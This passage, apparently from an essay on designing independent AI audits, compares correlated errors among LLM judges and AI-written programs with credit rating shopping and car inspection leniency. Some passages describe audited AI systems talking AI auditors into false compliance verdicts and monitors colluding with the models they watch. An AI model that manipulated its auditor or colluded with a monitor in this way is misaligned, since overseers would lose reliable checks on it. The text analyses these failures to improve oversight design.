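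Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults does not measure independence, because two programs can fail on the same input through different faults, as many of theirs had. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested whether failures were independent. They also noted that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. Knight and Leveson's own programs failed on average less than one time in a thousand, so poor quality was an unconvincing explanation for their failing together.

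The reply gives one side of the dispute, but it cites strong outside evidence. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, produced 20 programs at four universities using a method close to UCLA's, and also found that failures were not independent. A more rigorous process might still make joint failures rarer, although Knight and Leveson said that no controlled experiment had yet compared development methods on this point.

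Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics suggested. They rejected the assumption of independence for one problem, and wrote in 1986 that the technique might still work if engineers allowed for shared errors. But it is hard to know how large that allowance should be. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for the assumption are too weak to support it.

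### The same task, given to AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems that write software. They used 23 models in five coding agents and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial 200 tests. More than half of these 48 programs then handled all one million inputs correctly, but two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs. If failures were independent, this would have happened on about 115.

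Most of the faults were in two similar conditions, which both check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The error appeared in all three languages and in the work of several agents.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless regard their results as strong evidence for using several programs. Taking a majority vote in every possible group of three programs cut average failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and in any group of three the other two could outvote it. The vote gave much less protection against the common mistakes. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, close to the 429 at the 95th percentile for single programs. Adding a second and third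 verifier can therefore protect well against one incompetent verifier, but much less against an error that competent verifiers tend to share.

### How nine AI judges can be worth two

Developers and auditors often use language models to judge the work of other models, sometimes in panels that vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The main task gave each judge 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority's label as correct.

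The earlier formula for how many independent verifiers a group is worth comes from comparing variances. Record a 1 each time a judge is wrong and a 0 each time it is right. Suppose these errors have the same variance *v* for every judge and a correlation *ρ* between any two judges. The average error of *n* judges then has a variance of

*v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]/*n*.

For *m* independent judges, the variance would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

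*m* = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

Kohli measured the correlation for all 36 pairs of judges and found an average of 0.391. The nine judges were therefore worth about 2.18 independent votes, or 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391). Rounding this to two votes gives the correlation of 0.4375 used earlier. On two other sets of sentences, the panel was worth 2.35 and 2.48 votes. When the judges had to choose the better of two AI responses, it was worth 1.99.

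The nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, though doubtful labels on ambiguous items might explain part of the overall overlap. Kohli also drew ten labels per item from the pool of human answers and estimated that human panels would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. This treats people as interchangeable, so it may overstate the independence of auditors who trained at the same firm. The judges were also older than the leading models of late 2026, and classifying sentences is much simpler than auditing a company.

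### Agreement compared with majority voting

Adding judges to Kohli's panel brought little benefit under majority voting. The panel was right on 72.0% of the main items, while its best member alone was right on 71.8%. On the other three tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. More elaborate vote weighting didn't solve the problem. Using the best judge alone, however, requires a set of cases with known answers to identify that judge.

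*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one of the 15 gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but that answer was often outvoted, because models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Despite these results, a second verifier could still help under a rule that requires every verifier to approve, because weaker verifiers could not outvote a better one that has found a fault. In Kohli's main test, an average judge was wrong about 32% of the time, but all nine were wrong together on only 5.1% of items. Two independent judges with that error rate would both be wrong on about 10.5% of items, and three would all be wrong on about 3.4%. By this measure, the nine judges were equivalent to between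 two and three independent ones, slightly more than the headline figure suggests.

That is still much less protection than nine approvals appear to offer. When all nine judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Requiring unanimous approval also increases false fails. In the Colombian test, all 15 models could have approved a wrong answer on at most 1.6% of questions, but a single mistaken dissent would have blocked a right answer.

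Shared errors also affect tests in which one AI model marks another's work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used some models to judge others' answers to multiple-choice questions. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked an answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. An auditor who relies on an AI judge could therefore pass a faulty model even if nobody had influenced the judge. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against questions with known answers.

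### When the audited system can reply

The judges in these experiments never heard from the systems they were judging. An auditee usually gets a chance to respond, and an AI system can use it to change an AI auditor's mind. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an informal blog post by Rohit Krishnan, describes a small test of this with 150 invented cases about purchasing, requests for access to restricted systems, and the disclosure of a model's weaknesses. In each case, one AI system made a decision and defended it with some genuine evidence, but not enough to satisfy the stated policy. A second AI system, the auditor, should therefore have refused to call the decision compliant.

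The auditor first gave a private verdict. In most versions of the test, the audited system could then reply before the auditor gave its final verdict. A scorer checked whether the reply added new evidence or only redescribed the existing evidence. The auditor often noticed at once that evidence was missing, but in a small share of cases it accepted the decision, with or without caveats, after a reply that added none. In one set-up, a model had performed poorly for some small-business customers. The audited system conceded the weakness but argued that disclosure and follow-up testing would be enough, and the auditor changed its verdict to compliant in one in eight cases.

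Overall, the auditor wrongly reported compliance in about 11% of cases. This rate fell to about 5% when Krishnan reminded it to stay independent and not to accept confidence or a polished explanation in place of evidence. In the 25 cases where the audited system could not reply, the auditor never wrongly reported compliance.

These samples are too small to settle much. If the true error rate without a reply were also 11%, the chance of seeing no errors in 25 cases would still be about 5%. If the 150 cases were split evenly between auditors with and without the reminder, the fall from 11% to 5% would represent about four fewer errors, which could easily be luck. The staged design is still useful because it records what the auditor thought before the auditee replied. A regulator could ask human auditors to record their judgement before a developer comments on their draft.

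Krishnan considers a stricter rule. An auditor that initially objects that a requirement lacks evidence could withdraw the objection only after receiving that evidence or explaining why the requirement should not apply. He sees a drawback, because a reply can correctly reinterpret old facts without adding new ones. For example, a developer might show that the auditor misread a log, which would be a good reason to change the verdict.

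An AI system might secretly signal to its auditor instead of openly arguing with it. According to earlier research reviewed in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, monitoring becomes less reliable when the monitor runs on the same model as the system it watches and the two collude. Researchers have countered this by paraphrasing the text that passes between the system and the monitor, asking the system for its output again, or using a weaker, trusted model as the monitor.

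### Two firms on one set of accounts

France requires companies that publish group accounts to have them signed by two separate audit firms. The firms divide the work, review each other's share and issue a single opinion. In principle, a company that wanted to hide something would have to deceive or corrupt both. Denmark had a similar rule for listed companies but dropped it in 2005.

Nobody has a list of the errors that auditors missed, so researchers infer the quality of an audit from the accounts. They often look at abnormal accruals, the amount by which profits recorded before the cash arrives exceed what is normal for that kind of business. High figures can be a sign that managers have inflated the results. Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009), in *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement*, found fewer such signs in companies where one of the two auditors was a Big Four firm, and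 fewer still where both were. But every company in the study had two auditors, so the result is better evidence of the value of a large auditor than of the value of a second one.

Denmark offers a better comparison because companies there could choose a single auditor after 2005. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017), in *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit*, found that joint audits cost more but showed no clear difference in quality, as measured by abnormal accruals. The comparison is limited because companies chose whether to keep two auditors, and because abnormal accruals are a crude measure that could miss a real improvement. Even so, the study gives little support to the idea that a second firm of the same kind makes accounts much more reliable.

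Free-riding, in which each verifier relies on the other's work, is a plausible reason. In *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) model a large firm and a small one sharing an audit, and find that their combined evidence can be less precise than a single large firm's. This challenges the common argument that two firms must be better because they are harder to bribe. The model doesn't prove that free-riding occurred in France or Denmark.

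### Which differences reduced shared error

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of different kinds of variety. They had 12 AI models write programs for 224 problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of instruction, and combined the programs by majority vote. For each group of programs, they divided the improvement from voting by the improvement expected if failures were independent. The table gives the results for groups of three.

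| What varied | Share of the possible gain when all three were the same | Share when at least two were different |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of instruction | 41% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, but still lost more than half of the possible gain. The choice of models also mattered. The two models whose failures overlapped least achieved 59% of the possible gain in groups of three. For one pair of weak models, a vote among five of their programs did worse than the average single program. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a program had to handle. Programs that failed on different inputs often had the same underlying fault, so counting distinct failures can overstate how varied the programs are.

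Whether two models come from different companies is a poor guide to whether their judgements are independent. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven companies was worth only 1.93 independent votes. Rewording the question hardly changed the result, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

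Kim and colleagues found similar overlap among a larger group of models. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar errors. But two models sold by different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. An auditor therefore has to compare two AI judges' errors to find out whether they are independent.

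The studies disagree about whether models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The two groups used different tasks, and Kim's group measured whether two wrong answers matched, while Nogueira's measured whether two programs failed on the same tests. Neither result is a safe basis for predicting how the next generation of AI auditors will behave.

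Differences among people and among tools could be just as superficial. The shared failures in the 1986 experiment involved students from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart. A programmer with more than ten years' professional experience had failures in common with a student who had none. When Ron and colleagues tested AI-written programs, changing the language or the coding agent often left the pattern of failures exactly the same.

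But these experiments mostly varied who did the work, while everyone received the same specification or text. They did not compare auditors who read documents with auditors who attack the model, or auditors who rely on the developer's logs with auditors who collect data independently. Krishnan's trial varied what the auditor heard, but it was too small to give a reliable estimate. The case for combining different methods and evidence still rests mainly on the reasoning in the earlier sections. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* proposes a direct test, in which researchers would plant known faults in AI agents and have auditors with different degrees of shared technology look for them.

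## What happened when bond issuers paid for their own ratings

Credit ratings provide a much longer record of commercial pressure than the experiments do. They also show how several verifiers can approve the same product and all be wrong.

A bond issuer is a company or government that raises money by selling bonds. A credit rating agency judges how likely the issuer is to repay and publishes a grade, from AAA for the safest bonds to D for bonds already in default. Bonds graded BBB− or higher count as investment grade, and traders call the rest junk. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. The issuer corresponds to an AI developer and the agency to its auditor.

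### Why ratings have value even when they are wrong

Rating agencies originally charged investors, but subscribers could share ratings with people who had not paid. In the early 1970s, as cheap photocopying spread, the agencies began charging bond issuers instead, and investors could read the ratings for free. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in 1974, according to Jiang, Stanford and Xie's summary of *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the value of most bond issues, or up to $212,500 for a $500 million bond. If a better rating cut the interest rate on that bond by half a percentage point, the issuer would save $2.5 million a year.

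A high rating also gives some investors legal permission to buy a bond. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) explains that many pension funds and money market funds can hold only investment-grade securities, and that insurers need less capital to back highly rated ones. An insurer that doubts a AAA rating can still use it to satisfy its regulator, so the rating is worth paying for even if it is inaccurate. An AI audit that protected a developer from legal liability would have value for the same reason.

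Banks learned to create securities that met these rules. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) gives the example of an investor who may not buy risky corporate loans directly. A bank can pool many such loans and divide the income into layers, called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the highest can earn a AAA rating and the investor can buy it. Such securities are called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. They paid more interest than ordinary corporate bonds with the same rating, which made them attractive to investors bound by the rules. Typically, 70% to 85% of the securities in such deals were rated AAA.

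### Choosing the best of several honest ratings

An issuer can get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest, just like the developer that secretly hires several auditors. Suppose a bond's true quality is 70 out of 100, and each agency independently scores it five points too high half the time and five points too low the other half. A single agency's scores will average 70. But if the issuer gets scores from two agencies and publishes only the higher one, investors will see 75 three times out of four, and the published score will average 72.5.

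The published score is low only if every agency errs on the low side. With *n* agencies, this happens once in 2ⁿ times. If each agency's error is *e* points, the average inflation is therefore

*e*(1 − 2/2ⁿ).

| Agencies asked | Average published score if errors are 5 points | Average published score if errors are 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| 3 | 73.75 | 81.25 |

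In 2009, the economists Skreta and Veldkamp used this mechanism to explain why ratings had only recently become inflated, although issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. Agencies rating a simple bond will nearly agree, so the issuer gains little by shopping for the highest rating. Their estimates differ more for complex securities, so the issuer gains more by choosing the one that errs most in its favour. AI audits involve a lot of uncertain judgement, so a developer could gain a great deal from shopping even if no auditor was biased towards the developer.

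Investors could correct for the inflation if they knew how many ratings the issuer had sought. In the example, if they knew there had been two, they could subtract 2.5 points from the published score. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) cites theoretical work by Sangiorgi and Spatt which finds that such disclosure makes shopping harmless. But before the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, the investment bank arranging a CDO could pay a small fee to cancel a rating contract and keep the unwanted rating secret.

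Shopping also requires the agencies to disagree. If two agencies always made the same error, an issuer would gain nothing by asking both, but investors would also learn nothing new from the second rating. A regulator that made every AI auditor use the same method would reduce shopping but make it more likely that all the auditors would make the same mistake.

An issuer can shop for ratings only if it can keep some agencies from publishing theirs. Becker and Milbourn explain that Moody's and S&P rate essentially all corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, because they can work from published accounts. An issuer that dislikes its S&P rating therefore can't suppress it. But the agencies need private information to rate a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), so the bank can prevent a rating by withholding that information. AI developers can likewise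 prevent an audit that requires access to an unreleased model by refusing that access.

### When agencies inflate their ratings too

Agencies that lose business when issuers shop around for better ratings have a reason to become more lenient. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models competition between agencies in a market where issuers buy only the ratings they like and some investors take ratings at face value.

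A simplified example shows why the share of trusting investors matters. Suppose investors who do their own research would pay $90 million for a bond issue, while trusting investors would pay $100 million if it had a top rating. If trusting investors buy 40% of the bonds, an undeserved top rating brings the issuer an extra $4 million, which it can share with the agency through a higher fee. An agency that expects to lose $1 million of future business by giving the false rating would be tempted. If trusting investors buy only 5%, the false rating brings the issuer only $500,000, which is not enough to cover the agency's loss.

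Bolton and colleagues find that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when more investors are trusting, or when agencies expect to lose less from a damaged reputation. They also expect agencies to inflate ratings more in booms than in recessions. Competition does not solve the problem, because a second agency gives the issuer another chance to shop for a better rating. In the model, two agencies can serve investors worse than one, even if both follow the rating policy a single agency would.

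Former managers at Moody's described this pressure to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US government set up to investigate the 2008 crisis. Eric Kolchinsky recalled refusing to rate one particularly questionable CDO, but the banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Another manager, Gary Witt, said banks were willing to threaten to drop an agency from a deal to gain leverage in a dispute.

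Rating agencies seem to have favoured large clients. Griffin and colleagues cite research by He, Qian and Strahan, who found that large issuers of mortgage securities received more favourable ratings and that their securities later performed worse. Investors also demanded higher interest on these securities, which suggests that some had noticed the risk. AI audit reports have no market price from which readers could learn that others doubt them.

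### What changed when S&P began charging issuers

S&P began charging bond issuers four years after Moody's did, so researchers can compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. The comparison accounts for changes in the economy or in the quality of the bonds, since these would affect both agencies' ratings.

Jiang and colleagues found that S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's when S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only in bonds that were likely to bring S&P larger fees or had lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest. This pattern makes a general change in S&P's methods a less likely explanation for the rise.

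But higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. Issuers may share more private information with an agency they pay, and agencies consider such information only when the issuer is paying. S&P might therefore have learned that some bonds were safer than they looked. Some later evidence supports this explanation. After the change, issuer-paid agencies improved at predicting default relative to an agency that still charged investors. The study shows fairly clearly that having issuers pay raised S&P's ratings, but it doesn't show how much of the rise was unjustified.

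For an AI audit, this means that a developer's cooperation can improve the evidence while its money biases the verdict.

### What happened as Fitch grew

Fitch was a small competitor to Moody's and S&P until the late 1990s. Its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to test how competition affected Moody's and S&P's ratings.

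Ratings rose as Fitch's share of an industry grew. An increase of about 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with one firm in five moving up one step on the rating scale, such as from A− to A. Comparing each firm with itself over time and controlling for its finances reduced the estimate to about one in nine, which was only weakly significant. The effect was stronger for firms with more debt, which had more to gain from a good rating.

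Ratings also became less informative. In industries where Fitch had a small share, firms with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with investment-grade ratings, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share. Moody's and S&P's ratings became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded.

Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting. Strausz's model of honest certification predicts this effect. Ratings shopping is a less likely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly every bond anyway. The individual bonds that Fitch rated also tended to have lower ratings from the other two agencies, even though those agencies' ratings tended to be higher in industries where Fitch rated more bonds.

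But Fitch didn't choose industries at random, so something else about those industries could have affected their ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster where profits or borrowing were rising. However, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The claim that competition made corporate ratings more lenient is therefore plausible but disputed.

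Results from other markets are also mixed. Becker and Milbourn cite a study that found insurers' ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market previously served by one agency. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. A regulator cannot tell whether another AI auditor would raise or lower standards without knowing what the auditors compete on.

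### AAA ratings that exceeded the agency's own model

To rate a CDO, an agency's analysts use a model to estimate how many of the underlying loans could default together. The model then gives the share of the deal that is safe enough for a AAA rating. Analysts can depart from that figure, so comparing it with the share that was finally rated AAA shows how much they added to it.

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) made this comparison for 916 CDOs rated by one of the three big agencies. According to a 2009 draft of the paper, the agency allowed a larger AAA share than its model did in 84% of cases. On average, the agency's adjustments added 12.1% of the deal to the AAA portion.

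The agency made the largest adjustments to the deals that did worst in the model. In the bottom fifth, the model would have allowed an average of 42.6% of a deal to be AAA, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. For a $1 billion CDO, that would raise the AAA portion from $426 million to $694 million. The agency made almost no adjustment to the top fifth of deals.

An analyst can have good reasons to overrule a model, such as a deal's unusually skilled manager or extra insurance. Griffin and Tang found that such factors did not explain the adjustments, and that CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. If the analysts had been adding useful information, those CDOs should have done better than the model predicted.

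The agency also did not follow its own standard for AAA. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its standard for AA, one grade lower. Accounting for both problems, Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches had on average only enough protection for a BBB rating, close to the bottom of investment grade.

None of this proves deliberate fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, examined more than two million of the agencies' emails, and according to the 2009 draft, the evidence of mishandling was mostly limited to a few embarrassing ones. Analysts under pressure from clients could have sincerely believed that each adjustment was reasonable, like the accountants in the experiments on bias. An AI auditor could make such adjustments visible by publishing the result of its standard tests and its reasons for departing from it.

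Publishing the method has a drawback. The agencies let the banks' CDO designers use their rating software for free, so the designers often knew the likely rating before they applied. A bank could then adjust a deal until it just passed. An AI developer with a copy of the auditor's tests could likewise adjust a model until it passed, and the model might still be unsafe.

### Why two AAA ratings did not prevent failure

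Benmelech and Dlugosz studied 30,499 tranches of these securities and found that 86% had ratings from two or three agencies. They then compared the original ratings with those in January 2008.

| Number of agencies | Share of tranches downgraded by January 2008 |
|---|---|
| One | 12.8% |
| Two | 16.2% |
| Three | 21.8% |

Securities with more ratings look riskier in these figures, possibly because agencies were more likely to work together on securities that were complex or hard to rate. When Benmelech and Dlugosz compared securities of the same type and year, those with a single rating were about six percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three. Among securities that began as AAA, the gap was almost 14 points. Shopping would produce this pattern if issuers who could get only one good rating published that one.

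A case from 2005 fits this explanation. S&P's model treated defaults by companies in different industries as unrelated, which made CDOs look safer. After updating its rating criteria, S&P put tranches from 18 deals on a list for possible downgrade. Fourteen of those deals had ratings only from S&P. An analyst at the bank Nomura suggested that their issuers had probably shopped for the most lenient agency.

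But shopping for a single rating can't explain most of the failures, because so few securities had only one. In a study of 2,790 CDOs, Griffin and colleagues found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, even though investors paid extra for the second rating. Benmelech and Dlugosz may have reached a different result because their data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades, and their sample included many mortgage securities that were not CDOs. Either way, a second rating offered far less protection than two independent verdicts should.

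One reason was a shared mistake about how likely loans were to default together. Imagine a pool of 100 loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and a top tranche that loses money only if more than 30 default. If defaults are unrelated, the chance of a loss is less than one in 100 million. But suppose there is a 5% chance of a housing slump that raises each loan's chance of default to 40%, from about 8.4% in normal times. Each loan's average chance of default is still 10%, but the top tranche's chance of a loss is now about 5%.

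Benmelech and Dlugosz argue that the agencies' models underestimated this kind of shared risk. CDOs built from other securities were especially exposed to it. On average, 70% of their assets were securities backed by home loans, and about three-quarters of those loans dated from 2005 and 2006. Honest agencies could have underestimated this risk no matter who paid them.

But Griffin and colleagues found that Moody's and S&P disagreed more than their ratings showed. They obtained both agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs. On the same deal, the agencies' estimates of the chance of default differed by an average of 30.3%, and their estimates of how closely defaults were related differed by 57.2%. Under a common model, these differences would have changed the size of the AAA portion by 10.5%. Yet of the tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96.3% by value received a AAA from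 both.

The agencies reached the same ratings by adjusting their results towards each other's. When Moody's model allowed a AAA portion 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P set its own about 7% above its model's result. When S&P's assumptions about the loans were generous enough to make the AAA portion 10% larger than Moody's assumptions would, Moody's raised its own by about 3.5%. Griffin and colleagues call this catering, because the stricter agency relaxes its standards to keep the client. The two agencies did not discuss their assumptions, but the bank could tell one what the other was likely to conclude.

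Later downgrades make it less likely that the agencies moved closer together for the legitimate reason that each treated the other's view as evidence. Adjustments by either agency predicted these downgrades, and the agency that had originally considered a deal's loans riskier tended to downgrade it further. The agencies' separate models had contained useful warnings that were missing from the final ratings.

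Shared models and shared incentives therefore caused different kinds of failure. The agencies' models all missed part of the risk of a housing slump, which a different method or source of evidence might have revealed. In other cases, one agency's model showed more risk, but the agency gave the higher rating anyway. Having AI auditors submit their verdicts before they learn each other's would discourage free-riding and also make this kind of catering harder.

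### The proposal for a board to assign agencies

In May 2010, the US Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board to choose which agency gave each new structured security its first rating. The issuer would still have paid for the rating but would no longer have chosen the agency. This would have removed most of the reason for both shopping and catering, because an agency could not have won the next deal by pleasing the issuer.

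Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might treat an assigned rating as if the government had endorsed it. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea first. In a December 2012 report, the SEC's staff recommended further public discussion instead of a particular system. Griffin and colleagues noted soon afterwards that some observers already doubted that much reform would follow, and the SEC did not create the board.

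The objection about quality has some force. Random assignment worked in Gujarat as part of a package that also included repeating some of the auditors' measurements within weeks. A regulator can't check a rating that way, because no one can yet measure whether a bond will default in ten years. It could compare an agency's ratings with later defaults, but that would be slow, and a boom could make a careless agency look good for years. Random assignment also wouldn't have prevented the agencies' mistakes about the housing market if they had kept the same models.

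Bolton and colleagues suggest a reform that leaves the issuer free to choose its agency. The issuer would have to pay before learning the rating, and the agency would have to publish every rating it produced. The agency would then keep its fee even if it gave a bad rating, and the issuer could not hide that rating. The issuer could still take its next bond to a more lenient agency, however, so the reform would work less well for clients who return often, as AI developers do with every major model.

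Issuers still pay for most ratings. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes a continuing concern that neither regulatory penalties nor the fear of losing their reputation will deter agencies enough from inflating ratings. Some evidence suggests that regulators can help without changing who pays. The study of government ratings found that DBRS seemed to have used lenient ratings to gain business, but that stronger regulatory pressure reduced this tendency.

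### Whether reputation and investor-paid agencies help

Reputation seems to have restrained the agencies in the ordinary corporate bond market. Becker and Milbourn cite research by Covitz and Harrison on ratings from 1997 to 2002, which found that concern for reputation influenced Moody's and S&P more than conflicts of interest did. Investors in that market can compare a rating with public accounts and with the bond's price. Individual clients also matter less to the agencies than they did in the CDO market, where a few banks brought many deals.

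This makes it hard to infer from the good record of corporate ratings that AI audits would do as well. Becker and Milbourn point out that even corporate bonds give slow feedback, because agencies first rate many of them ten or twenty years before they fall due. But thousands of companies have ratings and some default every year, so investors eventually learn which grades to trust. A few audits a year of systems that rarely fail in public would give far less information.

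Another possible check is an agency with a different source of income. Egan-Jones, a smaller American agency, charged investors while its larger competitors charged issuers. Griffin and colleagues cite research by Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia that found its ratings were better. They also cite a study by Xia, who found that S&P's corporate ratings improved in response to competition from Egan-Jones, especially for firms that outsiders found hard to assess.

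Fitch earned its money from issuers, and its growth may have made Moody's and S&P more lenient. Egan-Jones took no money from issuers, and its ratings gave investors something to compare with S&P's. This supports the idea that when verifiers are combined, a second one adds more if its income comes from a different source. The support is indirect because the studies used different methods and neither set out to compare the two kinds of competitor. Investors could also buy a bond without Egan-Jones's agreement, so its influence came from making errors visible rather than from a veto.

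Investors also have conflicts of interest. A bond's owner may want its rating to stay high, because a downgrade can reduce its price or force a fund to sell it. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports an experiment in which the positions held by investor clients biased participants' ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the result. An insurer that pays for an AI audit could likewise prefer a lenient result if it has already sold the developer a policy and would have to explain the risk to its shareholders.

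Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that ratings shopping has led agencies to inflate ratings, but argues that stopping issuers from choosing and paying agencies would not be enough to make ratings accurate. An agency with no reason to please issuers may still have little reason to do careful research. Lucas suggests that revenue from investors might give agencies that reason. This would require that investors could tell good ratings from bad and that non-subscribers could not use the ratings for free. Agencies had avoided the problem of free use by charging issuers.

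## Evidence from company audits and safety inspections

Car and factory inspections are numerous enough for researchers to measure how inspectors' verdicts vary with competition and with who pays. By contrast, few AI systems will ever get an audit, and a mistaken credit rating can take years to come to light. Company audits are also harder to measure, but their worst failures have led to official investigations of what the auditors knew.

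### Car inspections in New York

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private businesses to run it. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so the stations can't compete by charging less. Most of them also repair cars, and a loyal customer is worth much more than the test fee. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate of over $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep. It also finds that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year.

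The pressure here is largely commercial. Inspectors earn hourly wages, and undercover operations have seldom caught them taking bribes, but the station does better if its customers leave satisfied.

The researchers obtained records of 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates across stations, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher (0.07 before the adjustments). Since about 7% of cars fail, this is equivalent to roughly one failure in a hundred becoming a pass. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

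The pass rate did not rise with the number of neighbours at stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. It also did not rise for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations. New stations, which need to win customers, responded about four times as strongly to neighbours as established ones. These differences suggest that the effect comes from competition for customers, rather than from where stations choose to locate or from mechanics in crowded areas learning tricks from one another.

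The best evidence of cheating comes from a difference in how the test treats older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes shortly before testing it, but this also resets some of the car's self-checks to incomplete. The state allows two incomplete checks on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so erasing the codes works more often on the older ones. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones.

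Local competition probably explains only a small part of the leniency. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail get a fraudulent pass. Even at 20%, false passes would make up about 1.75% of all tests, while the average station's 1.6 nearby rivals add only about 0.14 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the estimates concern an older test that is easier to manipulate, and drivers can travel further than two blocks. Still, limiting the number of AI auditors would probably not remove most of the leniency if auditors still depended on pleasing their clients.

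Sweden designed its car inspection market to reduce the incentive to break the rules. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, studied 22.5 million Swedish tests and still found that competition made inspectors more lenient.

Inspectors can also be lenient without falsifying anything. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* describes inspectors who test a borderline car repeatedly until it appears to pass. Because an AI model's answers vary between runs, an auditor could similarly repeat a test until the model appears to pass and report only the last run.

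### Who finds violations in factories

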